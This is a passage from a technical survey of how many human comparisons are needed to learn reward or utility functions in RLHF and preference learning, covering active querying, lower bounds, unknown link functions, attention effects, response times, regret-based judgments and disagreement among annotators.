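In RLHF, both responses in a comparison usually answer the same prompt, so any feature that describes only the prompt cancels out of the utility difference. If 100 of 300 features describe only the prompt, the comparisons depend on just the other 200 weights and can't be used to estimate the weights on those 100.

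*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect with numeric ratings. The learner can fit either the ratings themselves or the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt. When it fits differences and rewards are linear, the main error term is proportional to the number of independent directions in which responses to the same prompt vary.

Differences also remove any prompt-specific offset, such as higher ratings on a topic that makes raters generous. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which the hypothesis class can't represent these offsets. A learner that fits the ratings directly and then chooses the response with the highest estimate loses some reward with high probability, even with a very large number of prompts, whereas the probability that a learner fitting differences loses no reward approaches 1 exponentially fast. This lower bound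 applies to only one way of fitting ratings, so it does not show that every learner needs comparisons. Without offsets, fitting the ratings directly can be more accurate, because their absolute level is then also informative.

### Narrower and wider classes

The number of answers also depends on what the learner wants to know. To predict noise-free answers with an e1 of at most ε, Ge and colleagues report that a number of order (m + log(1/δ))/ε is enough for any distribution of pairs. They take this from the theory of halfspaces. (The classical guarantee for a learner that returns any consistent weight vector has an extra factor of log(1/ε).)

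The factor m is unavoidable here too. Suppose the data contain m − 1 kinds of trade-off pair, where the i-th kind trades feature i against feature m. The respondent's weight on each of the first m − 1 features is slightly above or below the weight on feature m, with equal probability and independently. The learner then can't infer anything about one kind of pair from answers about the others, so it has to guess on any kind it hasn't seen. If these trade-offs make up a share 4ε of all pairs, in equal proportions, and the other pairs are uninformative, the learner needs about 0.17(m − 1)/ε answers to reduce its expected e1 to ε. With 101 features and a tolerance of 1%, that is about 1,700 answers.

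Many features may be irrelevant to a particular respondent. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) assume that at most k of the m weights are non-zero, and that the learner doesn't know which. If the data cover all directions, the smallest achievable error in the data-dependent norm is of order k·log(m/k)/n, compared with m/n without the sparsity assumption. With 1,000 features of which ten matter, k·log(m/k) is about 46, so the learner needs roughly 20 times fewer comparisons, ignoring constants.

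Most of these 46 units come from having to find the relevant features. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten features out of 1,000, and the natural logarithm of that number is 54. The estimator that attains the optimal rate has to try every choice, which is impractical. Yao and colleagues also analyse a practical alternative that penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Its error is of order √(k·log(m)/n) in general, and k·log(m)/n under a further condition on Σ.

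Reward models may not satisfy the sparsity assumption. A smartphone buyer may care only about price, camera and design, but an embedding could spread each of these over hundreds of coordinates. The preference would then have hundreds of non-zero weights even though it depends on only three attributes.

A wider hypothesis class requires more answers. Suppose the outcomes are bundles drawn from ten goods. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods, the utility function has ten weights. Allowing each pair of goods to be worth more or less together than apart adds 45 weights. An unrestricted function of the bundle is still linear if every combination of goods has its own feature, but it has 1,023 weights. At equal coverage, its m/n bound is about 100 times as high as for the simple sum.

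Without features, the learner may want only the order of N items. There are N! possible orders, and a noise-free answer can at best halve the number that remain, so some orders need at least log₂ N! answers. That means at least 22 answers for ten items and 8,530 for 1,000. A linear utility with ten features can produce fewer than 2¹⁵² different orders of 1,000 items, so the same argument gives a lower bound of at most 152 answers.

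A passive learner needs many more comparisons than this count suggests. Two items next to each other in the true order give the same result against every other item, so only comparing them directly shows which is better. If each question compares a random pair, covering all neighbouring pairs takes about 127 questions on average for ten items and about 3.7 million for 1,000.

### Comparisons drawn from a starting model

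In RLHF, coverage depends on which language model generates the responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound for learners that receive only comparisons between responses from the starting model. It measures coverage by a factor C, which is large if the features vary much less under the starting model than under the target model the learner is meant to find. C can grow exponentially with R, the largest allowed distance between the parameters of the two models.

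The example has one prompt and d possible responses, each with its own parameter. If R limits the sum of the absolute parameter differences, the expected total absolute error is at least of order d·√(C/n). The worst starting model produces one response nearly all the time, so the learner has to estimate the other responses' parameters from a few appearances each.

If R instead limits the ordinary Euclidean distance, the worst starting model makes a single response extremely rare. The learner then has only one difficult parameter to estimate, so the bound no longer depends on the number of responses. Kim and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff for showing the worst dependence on coverage. A two-hypothesis proof loses the dependence on dimension in the same way.

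The bound implies that a learner restricted to pairs drawn from the starting model needs at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons to get within ε of the target parameters. Kim and colleagues also study a method that draws new pairs from the latest model after each round of training. Their guarantee for this method is on the order of the larger of R²/ε² and C·log(R/ε). For C = 10,000, R = 9.2 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound expression is about 1,000,000 and the guarantee expression is about 45,000. The second figure leaves out factors that grow at least with the square of the number of features, so the method's advantage is clearest when the target accuracy is high and there are few features.

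### Testing a claimed bound of d/ε²

In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) claim that any algorithm needs on the order of d/ε² comparisons to find an approximate Pareto front for d objectives. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes for which no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The factor d is surprising because their proof uses only two hypotheses.

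The proof uses d outcomes, where outcome i scores 1 on objective i and 0 on the others. The two hypotheses are the weight vectors (1, 0, …, 0) and (cos ε, sin ε, 0, …, 0), and each question compares outcome 1 with a random other outcome. The proof treats the second weight as zero under both hypotheses, although it is sin ε under one of them. Every comparison then has the same KL divergence, which the proof bounds by a term of order ε², giving a minimum of order 1/ε² comparisons. The proof then wrongly multiplies this minimum by d − 1 because each question picks one of d − 1 pairs. Choosing at random among equally informative pairs doesn't reduce the average information per question.

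With the correct second weight, some pairs are more informative than others. For ε = 0.1 and a noise scale of 1, the KL divergence is about 0.0011 for the comparison with outcome 2 and 0.0000025 for any other. With 11 objectives, only one comparison in ten is useful, and Le Cam's method gives a minimum of about 14,000 comparisons for 95% reliability. The factor d is therefore correct for this way of drawing pairs, but only up to a point, because the other comparisons still provide a little information. Their KL divergence is of order ε⁴, so the minimum never exceeds about 650,000 here, however many objectives there are. The two hypotheses therefore support a lower bound of order d/ε² or 1/ε⁴, whichever is smaller.

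The bound doesn't hold for "any algorithm", however, because a learner that chooses its own questions can always ask about outcomes 1 and 2. For such a learner, the method gives a minimum of only about 1,500 comparisons, whatever d is. The proof also concerns, at most, how hard it is to find the weights, not the Pareto front. None of the d outcomes is at least as good as another on every objective, so the front contains all of them under both hypotheses, and a learner could return it without asking any questions.

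The proof of the matching upper bound also has a gap. It shows that d/ε′² comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to bring the average loss within ε′ of the best. It then sets ε′ to ε² but keeps the number of comparisons at d/ε², when the substitution gives d/ε⁴.

Using more hypotheses strengthens the lower bound for recovering the weights. We can use d − 1 alternatives to (1, 0, …, 0) instead of one, each of which puts a weight of sin ε on a different objective. The learner doesn't know which objective to ask about, and each comparison gives substantial information about at most two of the alternatives. As long as ε² is below about 1/d, even a learner that chooses its questions needs on the order of d/ε² comparisons to find the weights.

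## How far choosing the comparisons helps

Two respondents who agree on every pair in a dataset may disagree on a pair outside it, and a learner that chooses its own pairs can ask about that pair. Suppose the features are helpfulness and brevity, the answers are noise-free, and the true weight on helpfulness is 0.7. The learner first asks about a pair whose ranking flips at a weight of 0.5 and finds that the true weight is higher. It then tries 0.75 and 0.625, halving the remaining interval with each question. After ten questions, the interval is about 0.001 wide. With random pairs, the same precision takes about 2,000 answers.

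### Halving along each axis

Ge and colleagues extend this search to m features. Their Algorithm 1 starts with the set of all permitted weight vectors, which has m − 1 dimensions, and gives it m − 1 perpendicular axes. For each axis in turn, the learner repeats four steps:

1. It measures how wide the remaining set is along the axis.
2. It finds the difference vector for which a tie would cut that width in half.
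3. It constructs two outcomes with this difference vector and asks which is better.
4. It discards the half that the answer rules out.

The learner moves to the next axis once the width is at most 2ε/√(m − 1). At the end, the remaining weight vectors fit in a box whose half-diagonal is ε, and the learner returns the box's centre.

According to their Theorem 9, this takes on the order of m·log(√m/ε) questions. With m = 10 and ε = 0.1, each width has to fall to 0.067. No width exceeds √2 at the start, so five halvings per axis are enough, for a total of 45 questions across the nine axes. The proof also allows each cut to miss the middle by a tenth of the width. Each answer then removes at least 40% of the width instead of half, so each axis needs six questions and the total rises to 54.

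The theorem guarantees that e2 is at most ε, but the algorithm achieves a tighter bound. It keeps the distance to the true weights within ε, and e2 is the square of that distance, so e2 is at most ε², or 0.01 in the example. The impossibility result for passive learners no longer applies, because the learner can choose the trade-off pairs itself instead of relying on a distribution to supply them.

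### One bit per answer

Any learner needs a minimum number of questions, however it chooses them. Each answer is one bit, so q questions have at most 2^q possible sequences of answers, and the learner can return at most 2^q different estimates. Every permitted weight vector has to lie within ε of one of these estimates. With two features, the estimates must cover an interval with shorter intervals, and repeated halving achieves this with the fewest possible questions.

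With more features, we can compare volumes. For m = 10, the set of permitted weight vectors has about 2,600 times the volume of a nine-dimensional ball of radius 0.1. Covering the set therefore takes at least about 2,600 estimates, and distinguishing that many takes at least 12 questions. For general m, the lower bound on the number of questions is roughly m·log₂(0.66/(ε√m)). When ε is much smaller than 1/√m, this is of order m·log(1/ε), so Algorithm 1 is optimal up to a constant factor.

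The two bounds are far apart when ε is fixed and there are many features. With 1,000 features and ε = 0.1, Algorithm 1 may use nearly 8,000 questions. But every permitted weight vector is within 0.1 of an average of 100 single-feature vectors, with repeats allowed, and there are only about 2⁴⁷⁹ such averages. A counting argument therefore cannot prove that more than about 480 questions are necessary.

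A learner can also try to reduce the volume instead of the width. Alon, Moran and Moran's *Sorting from Counterexamples* uses a theorem of Grünbaum, which implies that any cut through the centroid of a convex set leaves at least 1/e (about 37%) of the volume on each side. If the learner always cuts through the centroid, 18 questions shrink the ten-feature set to the volume of a ball of radius 0.1. However, the remaining set may be long and thin, so that two weight vectors in it are still far apart. Algorithm 1 avoids this by halving widths.

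### Noise brings back the square

When respondents make mistakes, an algorithm that relies on a single answer may discard the half of the set that contains the true weights. Algorithm 2 therefore asks each question T times. If there is a clear majority, it discards half of the set as before. If the answers are split almost evenly, it treats the true weights as close to the cut and moves on to the next axis.

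The number of repetitions depends on p₀ = F(ε/√(m − 1)), the probability of a correct answer at the smallest utility gap that matters. With m = 10, ε = 0.1 and a Bradley–Terry respondent with a noise scale of 1, this gap is 0.033 and p₀ is about 0.5083. The number of repetitions grows with 1/(p₀ − ½)², which is about 14,400 here. The formula in the proof also includes a factor for reliability, and for 95% confidence in the whole search it gives about 390,000 repetitions of each question, or 17.6 million answers for 45 questions.

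Theorem 10 gives the total number of answers as order log(1/δ)/(p₀ − ½)², which omits the factor m·log(√m/ε) for the number of different questions. Under Bradley–Terry, 1/(p₀ − ½)² is about 16(m − 1)/ε², so the total with that factor included is of order m²/ε², apart from logarithms. The proof of the corollary for this model gives √m/ε instead. The corollary still holds, because it claims only that the number of answers is polynomial. But Ge and colleagues use the smaller rate to argue that active learning needs far fewer answers than maximum likelihood on passive data, and that argument fails.

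Algorithm 2 can be much worse than passive learning. If ten features vary independently and uniformly and the true weights are nearly equal, maximum likelihood on random pairs reaches the same accuracy with the same confidence after about 41,000 answers. It needs fewer answers because it uses the link function to turn frequencies into utility gaps and uses every answer to estimate every weight, whereas a majority vote gives only the sign of one gap.

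Choosing pairs still helps if the learner also uses maximum likelihood. The most informative pairs are near-ties in which every feature differs as much as possible. For example, one outcome might score 1 on five features and 0 on the rest, while the other has the scores reversed. With such pairs, the expected e2 falls to 0.01 after about 3,200 answers, compared with 21,600 for random pairs, a reduction by a factor of about seven. No other choice of pairs would improve on this by much.

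Le Cam's method shows that the 1/ε² growth applies to every learner, however it chooses its pairs. If two respondents' weights on helpfulness differ by 0.01, their utility gaps differ by at most 0.02 on any pair, because feature differences never exceed 1. The KL divergence between their answer distributions is then at most 0.00005 per question. A learner that gets within 0.005 of the true weight 95% of the time therefore needs at least 32,000 answers, and halving the tolerance quadruples that minimum. Without noise, it needs seven answers, and halving the tolerance adds one more.

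*Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, by Canal, Massimino and colleagues, connects the two cases. They assume a person prefers whichever item is closer to an ideal point in d dimensions, and they measure the remaining uncertainty about that point by a volume ε. Any way of choosing pairs needs on the order of d·log(1/ε) comparisons. The guarantee for their own method adds a term of order d²·log(1/ε)/(εk²), where k measures how reliable the answers are. This term vanishes as k grows. In simulations with a dataset of foods, their methods estimated the ideal point more accurately over 40 comparisons than random pairs did, even when the simulated noise was Gaussian and the learner assumed a logistic link.

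Near-ties are also less of an obstacle for a learner that can choose its comparisons. Earlier, a passive learner failed on a pair with difference vector (−0.0001, 0.0001). A linear utility ranks that pair the same way as one with difference vector (−1, 1), but with a gap 10,000 times smaller. So a learner that can choose can ask about the second pair to predict the first.

This trick can't help if the respondent is nearly indifferent to the larger trade-off too. Suppose the weight on helpfulness is either 0.4999 or 0.5001. Whichever pairs the learner chooses, the KL divergence between the two possible respondents' answers to a million comparisons is at most 0.02, so for one of them the learner gets the sign of the preference wrong with probability at least 0.45. Linear utilities therefore remain unlearnable for prediction under the worst-case definition, even with chosen pairs, although the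 mistake reduces utility by at most 0.0002.

### Questions that nobody can ask

All the positive results so far assume that the learner can find two outcomes with any given difference vector. Ge and colleagues assume the learner can invert the feature map φ to any precision. As printed, their algorithms also fix the first outcome at x = 0 and add the difference vector to its features to get those of the second. If φ(x) = x, a trade-off vector then gives the second outcome a negative score on some feature, although scores must lie between 0 and 1.

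That part is easy to repair. To test whether the weight on one feature exceeds c, the learner can ask for a comparison of two outcomes. The first scores 1 − c on that feature and 0 on all others, and the second scores 0 on that feature and c on all others. Both have permitted scores. But with ten features and c = ½, an annotator might have to compare an answer that is half truthful and has no other merit with one that has no truth in it and is moderately good in nine other ways. A language model probably couldn't produce either answer, and a preference between them probably wouldn't be much evidence of how people judge ordinary answers. Ge and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and cite evidence that informative artificial texts can be produced for text classification.

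The feature map can also rule out most difference vectors. Suppose the m features are smooth functions of d underlying quantities. A pair of outcomes is then described by 2d numbers, while it takes m − 1 numbers to specify the direction of a difference vector. If m − 1 is larger than 2d, most directions don't correspond to any pair of outcomes the learner could choose.

Choosing which amounts of money to compare does not help at all if the answers are noise-free. A curved utility of money can be written in linear form with one weight per interval. A larger amount then scores at least as high on every feature, so no two amounts form a trade-off pair, and the answers are the same for all weights. The learner would need comparisons between lotteries, or answers with mistakes whose probability depends on the utility difference through a known link function.

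### Choosing from a fixed pool

A developer often has a pool of existing pairs and can choose only which ones to pay to have labeled. Whether this is much better than random sampling depends on the pool. If the difference vectors point in uniformly random directions, the number of noise-free answers needed for a prediction error of ε grows only like log(1/ε). Dasgupta shows in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that for some other pools the number grows like 1/ε, whichever pairs the learner picks.

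His example needs outcomes with three features, so that the permitted weight vectors form a triangle. For each pair of outcomes, the weights at which the two tie form a line across the triangle. The pool contains 1,000 pairs whose lines are tangent, at evenly spaced points, to a circle of radius 0.3 around the triangle's centre. One respondent has weights at the centre. Each of 1,000 others has weights just across a different line and disagrees with the first respondent only about that pair.

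Each answer that matches the first respondent's lets the learner rule out only one of the 1,000 alternatives. The learner may be wrong about any pair it skips, so it has to ask about all 1,000 to get e1 below 0.1%. A passive learner that draws pairs at random needs about 7,500 draws on average to see them all, so choosing the pairs saves only a logarithmic factor.

The same pool is even worse for estimating the weights. All respondents inside the circle give the same answers to every question in the pool, and some of them have weights nearly 0.6 apart. Even if the learner asks every question, at least one of these respondents has an e2 of at least about 0.09 with probability at least ½, by the argument about version spaces.

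Gonen, Sabato and Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Active Learning of Halfspaces under a Margin Assumption*, prove that the 1/ε remains even when the learner knows that no pair is close to a tie, as long as ε is not too small for the required margin. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) describes a similar obstacle when the data are normally distributed and one of the two labels is rare. Finding the first rare example takes many queries, and that example hardly helps the learner find the next.

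Adding a few pairs whose lines run through the centre of the circle can remove the difficulty. The answers to these pairs show in which direction from the centre the respondent's weights lie, and after about ten answers only a few of the 1,000 pairs are still worth asking about. Dasgupta shows that this restores the logarithmic rate, but the pool must be large enough to include such pairs. If they make up one pair in a million, the learner has to collect on the order of a million unlabelled pairs, although it asks about very few of them.

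Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman warn against reading too much into the 1/ε bounds, and show that active learning helps in the limit, often exponentially, in many problems where researchers believed it didn't. The bounds describe the worst respondent for each tolerance. In the pool of 1,000 pairs, tightening the tolerance beyond 0.1% requires no more questions, since the learner has already asked about every pair.

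Gonen and colleagues aim to approximate the best sequence of questions for a given pool. Their method picks each pair to approximately maximise the worst-case reduction in the version space. It needs at most 4(2m·ln(2/γ) + ln 2) times as many answers as the best method, where m is the number of features and γ is the margin. For ten features and a margin of 0.1, this factor is 242, so the guarantee is weak.

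With a richer class of utilities, the learner can face the same difficulty even if it may ask about anything. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, by Blum, Jackson and colleagues, retells an example by Angluin with 20 pairs of shoes. Any bundle containing a matching pair is worth $1, as is one secret bundle with one shoe from each pair. All other bundles are worthless. There are 2²⁰ possible secret bundles, so counting bits gives a minimum of 20 questions. But a question about the wrong bundle rules out only that bundle, so the expected number of questions is at least 2¹⁹, about 524,000, even if the respondent states the value of each bundle. A comparison reveals at most two of these values, so the expected number of comparisons is at least half that.

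### Ranking a fixed list of items

A learner may only want to rank a fixed list of items. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) studies a respondent who ranks n items, with known positions in d dimensions, by their distance from an unknown point. Linear utilities are a special case. The number of possible rankings grows like n^(2d), so identifying some rankings requires on the order of 2d·log₂ n noise-free comparisons.

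Their learner adds the items one at a time in random order and asks about a pair only if the items' positions and the earlier answers don't already determine the result. If all possible rankings are equally likely, it asks on average at most a constant times d·log n questions for n items in d dimensions. For 100 items in ten dimensions, the counting bound is about 100 questions, and in simulations the learner never asked more than twice that. A learner given random pairs needs at least about 4,600 of the 4,950 possible pairs to have an even chance of determining the ranking.

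Some rankings take many more comparisons than the average. Jamieson and Nowak place n items along a parabola in two dimensions and find a ranking that takes n − 1 comparisons to confirm. For 100 items, that is 99 comparisons, while the lower bound from counting the possible rankings is 24.

A respondent may also repeat the same mistake whenever the same question comes up, as a single person might. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers then doesn't help, which is a problem for Algorithm 2 as well. The learner can't reliably tell apart two rankings that differ in one comparison, so it can only aim for an approximate ranking. To decide the order of items i and j, it randomly samples other items whose order relative to i or j is still unknown, asks how i and j each compare with them, and takes a vote over those answers. The guarantee assumes that each sampled item has at least a one-in-three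 chance of lying between i and j. Answers about the other sampled items favour neither side on average. Given a two-dimensional map of 100 sounds, this method used 14.5% of all comparisons to rank them from human judgments of similarity. Its rankings disagreed with 31% of the judgments, against 23% for rankings read directly off the map, which was built from all the data.

The learner can even leave the choice of pairs to the respondent. In the setting Alon and colleagues study, the learner proposes a complete ranking of the n items in each round, and the respondent points out one pair in the wrong order. If the ranking comes from a linear utility with d features, the learner needs at most on the order of d²·log n rounds, plus d more for each false correction. The lower bound is on the order of d·log n rounds, plus the same addition for false corrections. It is not known whether d²·log n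 or d·log n is the right first term.

### Equivalences that no choice removes

Some ambiguities come from which pairs are in the data. If more detailed answers were always longer in the data, a learner can ask people to compare a short, detailed answer with a long, vague one. If each prompt had its own free constant, one comparison between answers to different prompts removes a constant, provided people can make sense of the question. But if two features have the same value in every possible outcome, no comparison can separate their weights.

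Choosing the pairs doesn't remove the other ambiguities, which come from the kind of question. Noise-free comparisons of riskless outcomes can't distinguish a utility from a strictly increasing transformation of it. Algorithm 1 finds the weights in 45 questions only because its hypothesis class excludes such transformations. Unless the hypothesis class fixes them, comparisons of lotteries leave the scale and an additive constant undetermined, and noisy answers with a known link and noise scale leave the constant undetermined.

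For rewards over time, potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states doesn't change any comparison of complete trajectories, so the learner can't detect it by choosing which trajectories to compare. If the noise scale is unknown and the class of utility functions doesn't fix the size of the weights, no choice of comparisons will reveal that size.

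## When the way people answer is unknown, or people differ

Under Bradley–Terry with a noise scale of 1, if item 2 beats item 1 in 73.1% of comparisons, we can infer that item 2's utility is higher by 1. This inference requires the link function, which developers don't know for real annotators. Developers also pool answers from many annotators, who may want different things. More answers of the same kind solve neither problem, but other kinds of data can sometimes solve them.

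### An unknown link that is the same for every pair

Suppose the learner knows only that a single strictly increasing link applies to all pairs. A higher frequency then means a larger utility gap, so the learner can rank the gaps but not measure them. If the true utilities are (1, 2, 10), item 3 beats item 2 more reliably than item 2 beats item 1. This rules out (1, 9, 10), where item 2 is closer to item 3 than to item 1. But (1, 3, 10) puts the gaps in the same order, so it fits the frequencies just as well with a different link.

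Two pairs with the same frequency must have the same gap, and for linear utilities this can be enough to find the weights. Suppose one pair has the difference vector (0.5, 0.1) in helpfulness and brevity, and another has (0.2, 0.8). If the respondent makes mistakes equally often on both, 0.3 points of helpfulness must be worth as much as 0.7 points of brevity. The weights sum to 1, so they are (0.7, 0.3). Neither pair is a trade-off pair, and the learner doesn't need to know the shape of the link. But the learner has to find two pairs that match and estimate their frequencies precisely. For frequencies near 60%, estimating the difference with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 4,800 answers to each question.

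### Attention and defaults that differ between pairs

The link may also vary from pair to pair. An annotator sees at once that an answer is rude but may miss a wrong date in its sixth paragraph. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* allows for this by writing the log-odds of preferring x′ to x as

ℓ = η + β·(u(x′) − u(x)).

The attention multiplier β is small when the difference is hard to notice. The default η is a tendency unrelated to the utilities, such as a habit of picking the first option or the longer one. Both can differ between pairs. The formula is a simplified model motivated by rational inattention, the theory that people stop examining the options when learning more would take more effort than it is worth.

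If the learner knows neither η nor β, the comparisons say nothing about the utilities. To see this, take any candidate utility v and any attention multipliers, and set the default for each pair to

η = ℓ − β·(v(x′) − v(x)).

The candidate then reproduces every observed frequency exactly. For example, with true utilities (1, 2, 10), β = 1 and no defaults, the log-odds are 1 for item 2 over item 1, 8 for item 3 over item 2, and 9 for item 3 over item 1. The candidate (10, 2, 1) reverses the ranking but still fits if the defaults favour the higher-numbered item by 9, 9 and 18 in those comparisons. Further answers would never provide evidence against it. A prior or a larger neural network would still pick one of these explanations, but the data would not favour it over the others.

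Ruling out defaults helps only a little, because the candidate (1, 9, 10) then fits the same log-odds with attention multipliers of 1/8, 8 and 1. In general, any utility that orders every pair the way the majority does will fit, so the learner gets only the ordinal information that noise-free answers provide.

For a single pair, the answers determine only the sum η + βΔ, where Δ is the utility gap. For example, doubling β and halving Δ leaves the sum unchanged. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* expresses this through the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the likelihood is to small changes in η, β and Δ. The matrix has rank one because these changes affect the likelihood only through the sum.

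Armstrong and Mindermann raised a similar problem in 2018 for agents whose rationality is unknown. A respondent who always picks the better outcome under u gives the same answers as one who always picks the worse outcome under −u. Preferring the simpler explanation of those answers doesn't obviously help, since the second explanation is hardly longer than the first.

### When unequal attention reverses a ranking

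Most developers fit Bradley–Terry without checking whether people pay equal attention to all comparisons. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives an example with three items, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose people easily notice the difference between B and C but need effort to notice how A differs from either. A then beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 88% of the time. The majority picks the item with the higher true reward in every pair, but if each pair comes up equally often, the fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first.

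Maximum likelihood makes each item's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. When every pair is compared equally often, the item with the higher average win rate therefore gets the higher score. A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, an average of 64%, so B gets the higher score even though A beats it 60% of the time.

Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds for A over B and for B over C should add up to the log-odds for A over C. In this example the first two are 0.4 and 2.0, but the third is 0.4 instead of 2.4, which is a warning that the model may not fit. A developer can test for such discrepancies whenever the comparisons form a closed loop. The test can't detect biases that add up correctly, which include the defaults of 9, 9 and 18 in the earlier example and any fixed bonus for each item, such as a bonus for length.

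Utility is again identified up to scale and a constant if attention is the same for all pairs and there are no defaults. If the only default is to favour the first-listed option, the developer can remove its effect by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the log-odds. The log-odds for the same item are βΔ + η in one order and βΔ − η in the other, so their average is βΔ. This requires enough answers in each order to estimate two frequencies instead of one. Averaging does not remove a preference for long answers, because that preference favours the same item in both orders.

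### What response times add

Response times can also help when the link is unknown (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021). Suppose the respondent perceives a utility difference d that varies from one occasion to the next but equals the true difference on average. They pick x′ if d is positive, and they answer faster the further d is from zero. The learner doesn't know how d varies or exactly how response time depends on it.

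Choices alone can mislead this learner. If d is +1 on 60% of occasions and −3 on the other 40%, x′ wins most comparisons, but the average of d is −0.6, so x is better. The usual models exclude this case because they assume symmetric noise.

For any distribution of d with a finite average,

average of d = ∫₀^∞ [Pr(d ≥ z) − Pr(d ≤ −z)] dz.

Response times make the two probabilities observable. Pr(d ≥ z) is the share of occasions on which the respondent picks x′ within some time limit, and Pr(d ≤ −z) is the share on which they pick x within the same limit. If they pick x′ at least as often as x within every time limit, the integral can't be negative, so x′ is at least as good as x. In the example, x is the more common choice among the fastest answers, but x′ is more common overall. The learner therefore can't tell from the times which option is better, but can tell that the majority choice isn't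 a reliable guide.

This remedy replaces an assumption about noise with one about response times. The new assumption fails if people need longer to read some options than others. The remedy also requires enough answers to estimate the whole distribution of response times.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* looks for the same kind of information in an experiment on perception. Twenty-five people made 31,854 judgments in total about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap between the two bars' distances from the target. The average response took 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. A single response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, while a single choice carried 0.0001 bits. The same gap affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others', which suggests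 that it is a poor assumption that everyone pays equal attention, at least when a dataset pools many annotators.

The paper concludes that response times could distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that annotators fail to detect. The experiment doesn't show this, because participants could see both bars. A wrong date probably won't change how quickly an annotator answers if the annotator never notices it.

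### Judging by regret instead of summed reward

A learner may also be wrong about what respondents are judging. The usual assumption is that people compare clips of an agent's behaviour by adding up the rewards in each. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a problem with this using two clips. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher sum of rewards because it doesn't include the crash, but most people would probably prefer the second.

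Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret. The regret of a step is the expected return that the agent gives up by taking its action instead of the best one available, and the regret of a segment is the sum over its steps. If every action has a certain result, this sum equals

V(start) − (rewards in the segment + V(end)),

where V is the highest return the agent can achieve from a state. The first car has high regret because its final state has a very low V.

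Comparisons based on regret provably identify the set of optimal policies, given unlimited answers about all pairs of segments of some fixed length. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only if every action in the segment is optimal. So the segments that no other segment beats contain exactly the optimal actions, and these determine the optimal policies. The proof uses only which segment in each pair wins more often, so it works with or without noise and doesn't require a known link function.

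Summed rewards don't have this guarantee, and Knox and colleagues describe three cases where they fail:

- Noise-free answers may not reveal whether a risk is worth taking, as in the earlier choice between a safe reward of 2 and an even chance of 1 or 10. People who judge by regret do reveal it. They prefer both results of the risky action, but they would prefer the safe action if it earned 9.
- Adding a constant to every reward can favour longer episodes, as noted earlier. In a maze where each step costs 1, adding 2 to every reward makes the agent avoid the exit. Comparisons of segments of equal length can't detect the change, because both sums rise by the same amount.
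- Comparisons of single steps can't reveal the discount factor, so a learner that doesn't already know it may choose the wrong policy.

Skalse and colleagues found that noisy comparisons of fragments are enough to determine an optimal policy. This doesn't contradict the second case, because their respondents also compare fragments of different lengths, including one with no steps.

Relying on regret requires respondents to recognise optimal behaviour, which is hard in a field where they have little expertise. The learner must also know that they are judging by regret. It can't find this out from the comparisons, because someone who judges by regret answers exactly like someone who adds up rewards in which each step earns minus its regret. In the maze, a step towards the exit would earn 0 and a step away from it −2. A learner that assumes summed rewards and sees only segments of equal length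 would recover these numbers up to a constant added to each. If that constant were more than 1, the agent would collect more by walking back and forth forever than by leaving.

### What a single reward represents when people differ

So far, one person has supplied all the answers, or the learner has treated the annotators as one person. Siththaranjan and colleagues asked in 2023 what a single fitted reward represents when annotators differ. If the learner fits a Bradley–Terry model and all pairs are compared equally often, the calculation above shows that the reward ranks items by their average win rate. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count.

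Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But if every pair is compared equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so the reward model puts B first. That might be the better choice, since B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 40%. But choosing B means deciding how to weigh people against each other, and the developers may not know they have made that decision. The ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. If most of the comparisons were between A and B, the reward model would put A first.

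Average win rates also don't reflect how strongly people feel. The earlier numbers for d can describe a population in which 60% prefer x′ by 1 and 40% prefer x by 3. If everyone answers without error, x′ gets 60% of the votes, although x has the higher average utility. To correct this, a developer would need a measure of preference strength that is comparable between people, which pairwise comparisons don't provide.

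### Means, variances and two anchor questions

A reward model can represent disagreement by giving each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, which is large for a response that some people love and others hate. If the rewards of two responses vary independently and follow normal distributions, the first wins with probability

Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that comparisons can't determine the absolute size of r or s. Besides the usual free constant in the means, the scale is free, because multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the probabilities the same.

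The ambiguity is worse when only two responses are compared. Suppose the first has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the second has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The first wins 84% of the time, and would still do so if we swapped the standard deviations, so we can't tell from the answers which response is the controversial one. Since many prompts have only two responses, the learner has to rely on features those responses share with responses to other prompts.

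Fang and colleagues solve the problem with two anchor questions about each response on its own. Each question asks whether the response's quality is above a fixed threshold, for instance "acceptable" or "good". If the thresholds are τ₁ and τ₂, and shares q₁ and q₂ of people say yes, then with z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂),

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.
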